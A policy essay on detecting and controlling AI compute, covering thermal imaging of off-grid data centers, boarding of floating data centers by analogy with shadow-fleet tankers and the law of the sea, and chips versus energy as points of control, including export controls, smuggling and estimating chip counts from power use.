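### The Memphis and Southaven turbines

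The best-known thermal images of an AI power plant came from an airplane. In March 2025, aerial photographs obtained by the Southern Environmental Law Center showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Memphis site. According to the center, local officials said the company was running only 15 of them. In April, a photographer flew over the site with a handheld thermal camera. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* reports that the pictures showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat.

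Early in 2026, the news organization Floodlight flew a thermal drone near the Southaven plant and found at least 15 of its 27 turbines running. Gillies writes in *Inside the reporting* that three experts, including a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, checked the images for the reporter, Evan Simon.

To fly the drone, Simon needed a pilot's license, a legal flight plan and a resident who let him take off from her backyard across the street. A winter storm delayed him by nearly a week. A satellite doesn't need access to nearby land, which matters most in a country where a reporter couldn't fly a drone at all.

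Counting equipment isn't enough to establish whether a data center is running. SynMax, an energy data company that sells thermal drone surveys, found a 52-megawatt data center building in Texas already running in January 2026, while an industry database listed it as under construction. At a site in Vineland, it found rows of installed cooling units that were completely cold.

### A gigawatt of heat in the sea

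Warming a cubic meter of seawater by one degree Celsius takes about 4.1 megajoules. Suppose a group of barges with a gigawatt of computing takes in seawater for cooling and returns it 10 degrees warmer. The flow would be:

1,000 megajoules per second ÷ (4.1 × 10) ≈ 24 cubic meters per second

If the power came from reactors on the barges, their own waste heat would roughly triple that.

Coastal power stations release far more heat than the data center would. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a 2006 study that used satellite images to track warm water from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant up to 100 kilometers from its outfall. The plant can generate about 5,900 megawatts, so at typical efficiency it puts about 12 gigawatts of heat into the sea. That is 12 times the heat from the data center's chips,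 or four times the total heat from a nuclear-powered version.

The data center's plume would be correspondingly smaller. If the warm water spread in a layer 5 meters thick and drifted at 20 centimeters a second, the plume would be roughly 240 meters wide, or two to three Landsat pixels, once mixing had cooled it to one degree above the surrounding water. An analyst could probably find it on a clear day if she knew where to look. It would mostly disappear in images from the older MODIS sensor, which has 1-kilometer pixels. HotSat-2 takes much sharper images, but it lacks the pair of infrared channels that scientists use to measure sea temperature accurately.

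The barges would be much easier to find than their heat. The reactor barge ABS designed is 172 meters long, or about 17 Sentinel-2 pixels, and a gigawatt site would need around a dozen hulls of roughly that size. A gas-fired site would also need a tanker every two or three weeks. Large ships on international voyages have to broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Analysts compare these broadcasts with radar images and look more closely at any ship that appears only on the radar. Crews can falsify the broadcasts, but they can't easily hide a 300-meter ship from radar.

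Teague and colleagues examined a harder case, a 150-to-200-megawatt data center on the seabed. They conclude that thermal satellites probably wouldn't detect its heat except in shallow, calm water, because the heat would mix with the water as it rose. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers, but ships' generators and wind farms hum at the same frequencies.

According to the seabed study, there is a better chance of catching a seabed data center during construction and repairs. Only about 60 cable-laying ships exist worldwide, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables the site would need. Repairs would also bring ships back. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. The study's site isn't off-grid, however, because it gets its power from shore. A gas-fired version would need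 a power plant at the surface, where a satellite could photograph it.

Analysts would also find it hard to tell from satellite images how much of a seabed site was in use. HiCloud's data center near Shanghai was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026, according to Teague and colleagues, though it is often described as a 24-megawatt site in full operation.

### Small sites and fleets

A 200-kilowatt wave-powered vessel would warm about 50 liters of seawater a second by one degree, far too little for any thermal satellite to detect. Its hull would fill a pixel or two of a Sentinel-2 image and could easily be mistaken for a fishing boat. Satellite images alone therefore wouldn't give a reliable count of a fleet like the one Panthalassa plans. Factory production records might help, as might records from satellite internet companies, which have to know roughly where each terminal is to send it data.

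The danger is limited because such a dispersed fleet would train large models poorly. Dispersal would not hinder inference (answering requests), so that is the use governments are most likely to miss.

On land, a company could split a training run among ten 100-megawatt sites with much less loss, but each site would still be ten times the size at which Clymer's program found everything. Working out that the ten sites belonged to the same run would be harder than finding them.

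### Who owns it and what it computes

It can be unclear who uses a data center, even a well-known one. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google as the chips' owner but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". AI companies often rent computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for a particular site are usually secret. To identify the user of an off-grid site on land, investigators could start with the land records, the gas supplier and the company that delivered the turbines. For a site at sea, they could start with the ship register, though it may lead only to a shell company.

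Satellite images are even less useful for proving what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think such images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. A large training run makes power draw rise and fall within seconds, but a satellite usually takes one picture per pass, and the cooling system smooths out the changes in heat. An image of a warm roof is consistent with a dangerous training run, a busy chatbot or a bitcoin mine.

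*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites. A government can usually arrange an inspection on its own territory, but abroad it would need an agreement or the host's consent. The largest land campuses take up to two years to go from empty ground to operation, so a government that noticed the land being cleared could have a year or more to identify the customer before the chips were switched on.

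## Sanctions-evading tankers and boarding at sea

On the high seas, inspectors would usually need the consent of the state whose flag a data center flies before they could board it. No government appears to have boarded a floating data center, but several have recently been stopping tankers that carry sanctioned Russian and Iranian oil. Those tankers are the best evidence of how well states control vessels whose owners don't want to be found.

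### How the tankers avoid control

These tankers tend to be old and change hands often. The Smyrtos, built in 2009, belonged to the Greek shipowner George Economou's group until February 2025. An apparent front company in the Seychelles then bought it, and later a Chinese company based in Hong Kong did, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Court Holds Captain of Shadow Fleet Tanker for Trial* (2026). A government that wants to punish the real owner has to trace these sales first.

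The Smyrtos claimed the flag of Gambia and later of Cameroon. Some registries accept such ships with few questions, and some ships claim a flag that no registry has given them. The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026) describes the Midag, which a shipping database lists as falsely flying the flag of Zimbabwe. The database also has no record of an insurer for it. Most large merchant ships get liability cover from an international group of mutual insurers. Sanctions-evading tankers use other insurers or none, so if one spills oil on a country's coast, that country may find nobody to pay for the cleanup.

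Crews also switch off or falsify their ships' position signals. In May 2026, Wall Street Journal reporters off Malaysia watched an oil transfer between a US-sanctioned tanker and a ship whose name was hidden under black paint, according to Hindustan Times' *The High-Seas Black Market That Keeps Iran’s Illicit Oil Flowing*. Such transfers make it harder to show where the oil came from.

Estimates of the fleet's size vary widely because they count different things. Hilgenstock, Pavytska and colleagues (2026) counted 176 tankers that carried Russian oil in June 2026 without Western owners, managers, flags or mainstream insurance, in *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker*. The EU had about 670 ships under sanctions by December 1, according to Moise (2026) in *Franța și Marea Britanie mobilizează 40 de țări împotriva Rusiei*. The Maritime Executive's *Gulf Conflict Gives a Boost to Sanctioned Oil Producers*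 (2026) gives the broadest count, more than 2,000 tankers that have ever loaded sanctioned oil from Russia, Iran or Venezuela.

The 176 tankers carried about 54% of Russia's seaborne oil exports in June. For crude oil alone, the share was 70% in May, according to Pavytska, Kravtsev and Petrenko (2026), in *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker*. French defense minister Catherine Vautrin recently said such tankers carry 80% of Russia's oil exports, which seems too high unless she meant crude. Iran relied on such tankers for nearly all its oil exports, the Journal reported in May.

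### Lists, registries and boardings

Governments began by putting individual ships on sanctions lists, which cut the ships off from ports and services in the countries that issued the lists. But of the 596 oil tankers the EU had listed by June 2026, 431 loaded at a Russian port again after being listed. China and India took more than half of the oil that the shadow tankers carried in June, and neither enforces EU sanctions.

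Pressure on registries had a clearer effect. Comoros and Gambia registered fewer tankers after European sanctions on the company that managed their registrations, and Barbados and Palau removed all their Russian tankers. According to Babel's *Study* (2026), which summarizes work by the research group CREA, the number of shadow tankers under false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 in June 2026.

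However, many owners moved their tankers to Russia's registry. The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers* (2026) reports that 107 tankers switched between January 2025 and June 2026, most of them already under sanctions. Other countries can't treat a ship with a valid Russian registration as stateless, so the pressure on small registries pushed some tankers toward a state that will protect them.

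Boardings have increased but are still rare. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot counted 18 inspections in total by December 4, according to The National's *Paris summit puts Russian ships on notice of boardings* (2026). Ministers from about 40 countries met in Paris that day and promised more. They also discussed a group to monitor tankers' insurance, because doubts about a ship's cover can trigger a boarding, according to WSOC-TV's *European diplomats vow a tougher clampdown on Russia’s shadow fleet*. But European navies are short of ships and crews, according to The Straits Times' *Western allies to weigh more ship boardings to disrupt Russia’s shadow fleet* (2026).

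Many of the boarded ships soon sailed on. EU forces boarded the Midag in the Mediterranean on November 13 and the Soufia 1 off Oman on December 1, found that neither had a valid flag, and let both continue. The Straits Times' *EU naval force boards vessel in Indian Ocean* covers the Soufia 1 case. France detained the DF Peak at Réunion for six weeks and released it after a fine of about $1 million, according to The Maritime Executive's *France Releases Stateless Tanker DF Peak After $1M Fine* (2026).

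The United States got a much stronger result against Iran by using its navy in a war. In April 2026, Iranian oil exports were at their highest in years. The US reimposed a blockade in mid-July, and by September a tracking service had seen no Iranian crude cross the blockade line for 60 days, according to Gulf News' *Iran oil exports 'near zero' as US blockade reshapes Gulf trade*. A navy can evidently stop sanctioned tankers if its government is prepared to stop them all. But a blockade is an act of war, so few governments would use one to enforce a rule about computing.

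### When a warship may board

A flag state can let another country board its ships. In December 2025, US forces boarded the tanker Centuries with Panama's permission. A former boarding officer's account for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests that states offering flags of convenience commonly give permission because they have no real connection with the ship. A lax registry can therefore make a ship easier for other countries to board, even though it also makes the ship harder to regulate.

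Without consent, a warship can use the "right of visit" in Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It needs reasonable grounds to suspect that a ship:

- is engaged in piracy, the slave trade or unauthorized broadcasting
- has no nationality
- actually has the warship's own nationality, whatever flag it shows

The warship sends a boat with an officer to check the suspected ship's documents, and the officer can search further if suspicion remains. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the owner can claim compensation. The right to board doesn't cover warships or government ships on noncommercial service.

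Lawyers disagree about what a state may do after boarding a stateless ship. Addleshaw Goddard's *Legal framework* describes two theories. One allows any state to apply its own law to the ship. The other requires the state to have a connection to the ship, such as the nationality of the crew or the real owner.

A coastal state has wider powers in its own waters and can chase an offender from there onto the high seas under Article 111, which Barrot cited in defense of the tanker boardings. But the chase has to begin in the pursuing state's own zones, according to a legal commentary from UiT, a Norwegian university, so Article 111 can't justify stopping a ship first encountered in mid-ocean. In international straits such as Dover, ships have a right of transit that leaves the coastal state very little power to board them (KSE, 2026).

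The UN Security Council can override these limits. In 2016 it authorized states to inspect ships on the high seas off Libya for illegal weapons, provided they first made a good-faith effort to get the flag state's consent. The Council could authorize similar inspections for AI if no permanent member vetoed them.

### Three boardings and the court cases that followed

French forces stopped the Boracay off Brittany in September 2025 because it showed no flag. The crew then raised a false flag of Benin, according to The Insider's *Капитан танкера Boracay российского «теневого флота» приговорён во Франции к году тюрьмы*. The French took the ship to Saint-Nazaire and released it after several days. Estonia had detained the same ship five months before the French stopped it, under another name and another invalid flag.

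In March 2026, a French court sentenced the captain, Chen Zhangjie, in his absence to a year in prison for disobeying the order to stop. The court rejected his lawyer's argument that France had no jurisdiction in international waters, and the lawyer planned to appeal. By then the ship was carrying Russian crude again under the name Phoenix, according to The Maritime Executive's *French Court Sentences Shadow Fleet Tanker's Captain to One Year in Prison* (2026).

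British forces boarded the Smyrtos in international waters in the English Channel on June 14, 2026. MIR Online's *Why Russia’s Shadow Fleet Is Harder To Stop Than It Looks* explains that the boarding was lawful under Article 110 because the ship was stateless, not because of sanctions. Cameroon had removed the ship from its register.

Britain charged the captain, Ajay Pant, with breaking its sanctions on Russian oil. UA.News' *Tanker captain charged in Britain over sanctions against Russia* notes that states' right to apply their own sanctions in international waters is disputed. Pant's trial is due to begin on December 15. Schuler (2026) reported in *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil* that the ship was still at anchor off southern England on December 3 with its oil on board.

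The US seizure of the Bella 1 had the weakest legal basis of the three. In December 2025 the Coast Guard tried to board it under an American seizure order, saying it was falsely flying Guyana's flag. The crew fled across the Atlantic, and during the chase Russia registered the ship as the Marinera. US forces seized it near Iceland on January 7 with British help. According to a legal assessment in Just Security, Washington apparently still considered the ship stateless, which is hard to defend if the Russian registration was valid. The captain pleaded guilty in June to several charges, including disobeying the Coast Guard, so no trial settled whether the ship was stateless.

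A state that boards a ship lawfully can still lose in court. Finland prosecuted officers of the Eagle S over damaged seabed cables, but a court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and the state had to pay about €193,000 of the defendants' costs, according to India's National Maritime Foundation.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

Governments faced a similar problem with weapons cargoes two decades ago. In December 2002, a Spanish warship stopped the So San in the Arabian Sea at the United States' request. The ship flew no flag, and the boarding party found 15 North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen said it had bought them. The White House concluded that international law didn't forbid the sale and let the ship deliver its cargo.

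Partly in response, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003. Eleven countries agreed on its principles that September, and more than 100 have since endorsed them. These countries promise to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related materials to or from countries and groups of concern. They also promise to share intelligence, search suspect ships in their own waters and "seriously consider" letting others board ships under their flags. The principles aren't binding and don't create a new right to board ships. The initiative alone wouldn't have allowed another country to confiscate the So San's missiles.

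The United States signed binding agreements with 11 flag states, including Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, the three largest registries. The agreements cover weapons and related materials, not oil or computing. Under the 2004 agreement with Liberia, an American officer who suspects a Liberian ship of carrying such a cargo asks Liberia for permission to board. If Liberia acknowledges the request but doesn't answer within two hours, the United States may treat the silence as consent. Liberia keeps the first right to prosecute but can waive it.

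The initiative's best-known success began in October 2003, when American and British intelligence learned that the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship, was carrying parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges to Libya. At the German government's request, the owner diverted the ship to Taranto, Italy, where inspectors removed the parts without a boarding at sea. Libya gave up its weapons program two months later. Some officials have disputed how much credit the initiative deserves, since Libya was already negotiating and the governments involved could have made the same request without it.

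The two cases differed in more than the cargo. Libya had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its secret nuclear weapons program violated the treaty, whereas neither North Korea nor Yemen had broken a treaty by trading missiles. The BBC China also had an identifiable owner with a reputation to protect, and the owner's home government cooperated.

### Where the comparison with data centers holds

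A company that wanted to hide a floating data center could use the same shell companies and registries as the tankers. If one registry struck the vessel off, another might accept it. A government that saw the data center as a national asset might offer its own flag, as Russia has done for tankers. Evidence from the tankers suggests that sanctioning such a vessel would achieve little unless the companies and countries it depended on enforced the sanctions.

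A navy could also struggle to inspect so many vessels. Barrot's 18 inspections took place over about a year and a half. At that pace, visiting each of the 5,500 wave-powered vessels in a gigawatt fleet once would take more than 400 years. The vessels would also be harder to reach than tankers, which have to load at known ports and often pass through narrow waters near European navies. Vessels circling in the Southern Ocean would be much farther from any coast guard.

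### Where the comparison fails

A tanker owner needs to avoid attention only until the oil changes hands, but a floating data center has to keep earning money for years. Throughout that time it needs spare parts, new chips and a data link, and governments can approach each supplier on land. Falsifying the vessel's broadcast position wouldn't hide it from its satellite provider.

The provider could cut the link in minutes, which would immediately end an inference business but not necessarily a training run on a large barge. The chips could keep working on data already aboard, and someone could carry the finished model to land on a pocket-sized drive, which can hold even a trillion-parameter model.

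Seizing a tanker's cargo keeps the oil from its buyer, but the owner of a seized data center may already have a copy of the model on such a drive. Customers usually want to know who handles their data, but a reseller could hide where a chatbot's answers are computed, much as passing oil through several ships can hide where it came from.

The government has a clearer advantage in the money at stake. The Smyrtos carried about 98,000 tonnes of oil, or some 720,000 barrels, worth about $50 million at $70 a barrel. A 100-megawatt barge with its chips would cost around $3.8 billion at the same cost per megawatt as Colossus 2. A tanker owner might accept a six-week detention and a million-dollar fine as a business expense, but the barge's owner would lose weeks of income from chips that soon become outdated. The barge's lenders and insurers would probably insist on a reliable flag from the start.

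This argument is weaker for small vessels. By Panthalassa's own figures, a full-size vessel with chips could cost $10 million to $15 million, so an owner of thousands could afford to lose a few. Nobody would be aboard, so a boarding party would face no resistance but would have no captain to arrest. Governments have relied heavily on captains in the tanker cases. Here, governments would have to find the operators on land.

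### What a boarding over AI would require

At present, a navy could board a foreign data center on the high seas only with the flag state's consent or on grounds unrelated to AI, such as a missing flag. If it found a very large training run, it would be in much the same position as the Spanish crew that boarded the So San, because no treaty bans such computing. It would have nothing to enforce unless the vessel or its owners had broken a national law that validly applied to them. France was able to fine the DF Peak's owner for failing to prove the ship's flag, an offense under the French transport code, according to The Brussels Times' *Suspected Russian ghost tanker to be released, owner fined* (2026). A government might fine a data center's owner on the same grounds, but the owner could fix the paperwork and continue training.

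Article 110 also refers only to ships. If a moored platform counted as an installation, the convention would give no equivalent right to visit it.

A treaty would therefore have to make some kinds of computing unlawful or subject to declaration, and let other states board to check. The law of the sea already does both for pirate radio. Article 109 defines unauthorized broadcasting from the high seas and lets several states prosecute it, including any state where people can receive the signal. Article 110 lets those states' warships board the station. The definition covers only radio and television broadcasts to the general public, so it wouldn't fit a model answering individual requests. But it shows that governments have been willing to allow boarding because of what a ship transmits.

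Agreements with flag states would be quicker to negotiate. One modeled on Liberia's could apply to any vessel with more than, say, 10 megawatts of computing equipment. The owner would have to declare the chips and keep records of large training runs as a condition of registration. The flag state would answer a request to board within two hours, and inspectors could examine the records as well as the machines. The agreement would also have to specify who could stop a training run, who would prosecute, and who would pay for damage or lost computing time after a mistaken search.

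An owner could still change flags, but a large registry could require notice before a vessel left and tell its partners. The partners would then have a chance to act before the transfer, at least if the new flag state wasn't determined to protect the vessel. Most of the value would probably come from the declarations and from respectable owners' willingness to comply, as with the BBC China, rather than from the boardings.

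### The objection from freedom of navigation

Exclusive flag-state jurisdiction protects ordinary trade from powerful navies. If the United States could stop a Chinese data center because it considered a training run dangerous, China could claim the same right over an American one, and could extend the claim to other vessels that carry servers, such as research ships. Countries disagree about which AI systems are dangerous, so the risk of abuse would be greater than with slavery or piracy, which nearly every government condemns.

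Checking a ship with an invalid flag is law enforcement under Article 110, not piracy, as the German institute IFHV explains. This is a good answer to the Kremlin, which has called Europe's plans to board tankers "banditry". But it wouldn't cover a properly registered data center whose only offense was running a model that another government feared. Boarding such a vessel would respect freedom of navigation if the flag state agreed, and would break the existing rules otherwise.

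Boarding a data center at sea could also be dangerous. When Estonia's navy tried to divert a suspected shadow tanker in May 2025, Russia sent a fighter jet and the Estonians abandoned the attempt. A government that relied on a data center for military work would have at least as much reason to defend it.

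## Energy compared with chips as a point of control

A floating data center's AI chips have to be installed before it leaves port, and a government that could keep those chips from the owner might never need to board the vessel. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through its hardware. It argues that hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from a concentrated supply chain. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm at almost no cost, but a chip in use by one customer can't do another's work. Energy is also a physical input, so the same tests apply to it.

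### The four properties

A resource is detectable if outsiders can find people who use a lot of it. A gigawatt of electricity is hard to hide because it needs large equipment and ends up as heat. Chips are much easier to hide, since a crate can hold a server with eight of them. When Sastry and colleagues call hardware detectable, they mean large clusters, and part of their evidence is the electricity those clusters use. Much of the detectability of chips therefore comes from their energy use. For example, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling.

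Chips are more excludable than energy, meaning that it is easier to keep a particular user from having them. A utility can disconnect a customer, but that customer can generate its own power from gas or wind. A company that can't buy or rent leading chips has no comparable way to make its own.

A resource is quantifiable if a regulator can measure it and write a limit in numbers. Electricity is easy to meter, but a new chip does more computing per kilowatt-hour than an old one. Inspectors can count chips, and each model has a known speed, so a government can set a limit in units of computing.

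The fourth property is a supply chain with few providers. Energy mostly lacks it, because thousands of companies sell gas, turbines, solar panels and electricity. Uranium enrichment is an exception, with four main companies, but they answer to rival governments.

Chips work well as a point of control because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make almost all advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data center graphics processors (GPUs, the usual type of AI chip) when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Design is probably the weakest point of control, since Google and Amazon now design their own chips, but they still need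 an advanced factory to make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think there are few enough of these factories for governments to track every new AI chip or, in the worst case, halt production. They also think nobody could currently build a secret factory for leading chips.

### What export controls achieved

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, and the US and its allies also restrict sales of the machines used to make them. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The controls don't explain the whole gap, because American companies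 have also spent far more on data centers.

Smuggling is the most obvious gap in control over chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, though the number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In its median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a tenth of the training capacity China acquired that year. Epoch AI published a somewhat higher estimate in April 2026. Trade records also look suspicious, because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

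American prosecutors have charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro over the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, and allege that more than $510 million of them went on to China. According to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*, the men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers in Supermicro boxes after the real ones had gone. In October 2026, the authorities arrested the owner of a small California company, whom they accuse of sending over $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore (Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*).

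Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts rented and smuggled chips as well as legal ones, and puts China's share of the world's computing power at about an eighth.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to close this route. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license for chips going to a data center "anywhere in the world" that will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. The limit also applies to linked data centers that share work, and it can cover chips already installed if their use changes.

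"Anywhere in the world" presumably includes the high seas. Since 750 H100s need about a megawatt, five or six of Panthalassa's planned 200-kilowatt vessels could exceed the limit if they worked together for a Chinese customer. Unlike power permits, the rule also gives officials the authority to act based on who is using the computing and how much. However, export controls don't limit what an American company trains in the United States.

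The controls also work only if a government wants to use them. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the proceeds. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s in China. On December 3, congressional leaders got the last approval they needed to add three tougher bills to the annual defense package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. One would block sales of the more powerful Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and another would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

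### Checking where chips are

The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to detect whether exported chips have been diverted. One method is to send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the sender. The chip also has to prove its identity, or another machine could reply in its place.

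The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

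Nvidia already has software, Fleet Intelligence, that can report where its chips are. Installing it was originally optional, but Nvidia now says it will be mandatory for companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a very small share of the world's AI chips. The software also can't switch a chip off, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

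The Chip Security Act would also let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead of electronic checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice, so that owners can't move anything first. She says she has no legal background, but the dummy servers in the Supermicro case support her point.

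Timing a chip's reply would be a poor way to locate it at sea. Panthalassa's satellite link adds about a tenth of a second, and a chip that takes that long to answer could be up to 15,000 kilometers away. A circle with that radius covers about 85% of the Earth's surface, so the test couldn't show that the chip was outside China. The satellite provider's records of its terminals' locations would be much more useful.

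### A data center at sea needs the same chips

A developer who generates power from waves still has to buy chips from the same few suppliers and replace them every few years to stay competitive. At the current rate of improvement, a three-year-old chip does a little over a third as much computing per watt as a new one. A developer on land who can't get new chips might partly compensate by finding more electricity for old ones. The owner of a 100-megawatt barge can't easily do that, so a chip embargo should hurt a site with a fixed power supply more than most.

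However, the embargo would have to be tight. A 100-megawatt barge could run about 64,000 H100s. If all the chips in CNAS's median estimate of smuggling in 2024 were H100s, they would have filled two such barges. A 200-kilowatt vessel needs only about one rack of newer chips.

### The case for and against energy

Chips keep working for years after their maker refuses to sell any more, but they stop as soon as they lose power. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore make cutting the electricity the last resort in their own scheme for controlling chips. If inspectors at a monitored site can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator can cut power to every chip from one point. Energy other than nuclear fuel is also hard to stockpile in large amounts, and large sites are visible from space.

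A government can stop a data center by cutting its power only if it controls the source the site uses, and disconnecting a site from the grid won't stop one with its own turbines. Developers can also replace one source with another quickly, as xAI did when it brought in trailer-mounted turbines for Colossus. And nearly every source of energy has ordinary uses, so restricting gas or electricity in general would affect hospitals and homes, while restricting the most powerful AI chips would affect few other businesses.

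Several authors still want to monitor energy. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that five included power monitoring and seven included a registry of chip locations. One of the five, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), notes that a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, and says that probably no large data center currently runs on buried power lines.

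*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes monitoring off-grid generation as well as the grid. It also notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers could power about 100,000 H100s, so a government might be able to supply a large data center in secret despite this monitoring.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more skeptical of monitoring through utilities. A data center that draws a steady 10 megawatts can look like a paper mill or a chemical plant in a utility's records, and the utility has to be willing to share those records. They add that anyone who wants to hide a data center can generate power off-grid, which may attract less suspicion as governments encourage data centers to bring their own supply. Monitoring through utilities would miss sites with no utility connection.

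### Scarcity and control

Even if power is the main limit on AI's growth, as investors and developers often say, it doesn't follow that a government could use power to control AI. A shortage slows everyone who needs the resource, but it doesn't by itself let one party choose whom to slow, as a chokepoint does.

The shortfall in grid operator PJM's July capacity auction reflects real scarcity and may well delay AI companies, regardless of which models they plan to train. But it affects only one region, so a company can build in another.

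A bottleneck is more useful as a means of control if a supplier can refuse one customer while serving the rest, and that customer can't find a substitute in time. Leading chips meet both conditions better than any common source of energy. Large gas turbines meet them partly. Sanctions made it hard for Russia to count on Western turbines, but it ordered floating reactors for the Baimskaya mine instead. HALEU, the more highly enriched reactor fuel, meets both conditions for now in the United States, because the Energy Department decides which developers get it.

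Scarcity can still strengthen a chokepoint that already exists. Nvidia offers its official cloud partners preferred access to chips, and it has begun to require new partners in Southeast Asia to join Fleet Intelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Cloud companies would have less reason to accept that condition if chips were plentiful.

A landlord with scarce power can also choose its tenants. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is under investigation over suspected chip diversion, which it denies. In April, its landlord in Malaysia ended its 68.4-megawatt contract and gave the capacity to another customer. But Megaspeed can look for another landlord, whereas a company that Nvidia refuses to supply has few other sources of chips.

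### Estimating chips from power

Energy may be most useful for checking what an owner says about its chips. Suppose a barge operator declares 20,000 H100s, and fuel records show that the barge uses a steady 60 megawatts. With its share of the server, each H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts. At a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2, the barge could run:

60,000 kilowatts ÷ (1.3 × 1.2) ≈ 38,500 chips

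The real draw could be 1.0 to 1.4 kilowatts per chip, depending on how hard the chips work and how much networking and storage they need. The PUE could be 1.1 to 1.4. Those ranges give 31,000 to 55,000 chips. If the power figure came from satellite images and could be wrong by a factor of 1.4, the range would widen to 22,000 to 76,000.

Even so, the declared 20,000 is too low, and inspectors would have good reason to visit. They might find that the operator had declared the wrong chip model. At Epoch AI's figure of 2.7 kilowatts per chip, 60 megawatts would run about 22,000 of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips, which do far more computing than H100s, so a declaration that omits the chip model is nearly useless for this check.

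It would not detect small deceptions. Another 2,000 H100s, more than twice the limit in the new American rule, would add only about 3 megawatts, which is well within the error.

The check works better in the other direction, when a company has bought more chips than its site can power. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, reports that US officials found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers. The officials said one buyer in Thailand lacked the 100 megawatts its servers needed. Such a shortfall helps investigators decide which buyer to question, though it doesn't prove smuggling, since the buyer could be storing the servers until a building is ready.

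Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November that data centers would have to disclose both figures used in this comparison, their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites Tom's Hardware's objection that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power alone. That is true of an exact count, but a rough estimate was enough in the Thai case.

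A more serious problem is that the Malaysian rule will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). An operator whose power use looked too high for the GPUs it declared could say the excess went to chips it didn't have to declare. Landlords that rent out space and power may also know little about what their tenants run.

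An off-grid site makes the comparison harder because no utility measures its power. The authorities could use the supplier's delivery records for a gas-fired barge. A nuclear plant's operator has to record the reactor's heat output. A wave-powered vessel uses no fuel, so only its operator has a record of its output. The size of its generator still limits how many chips it can run.
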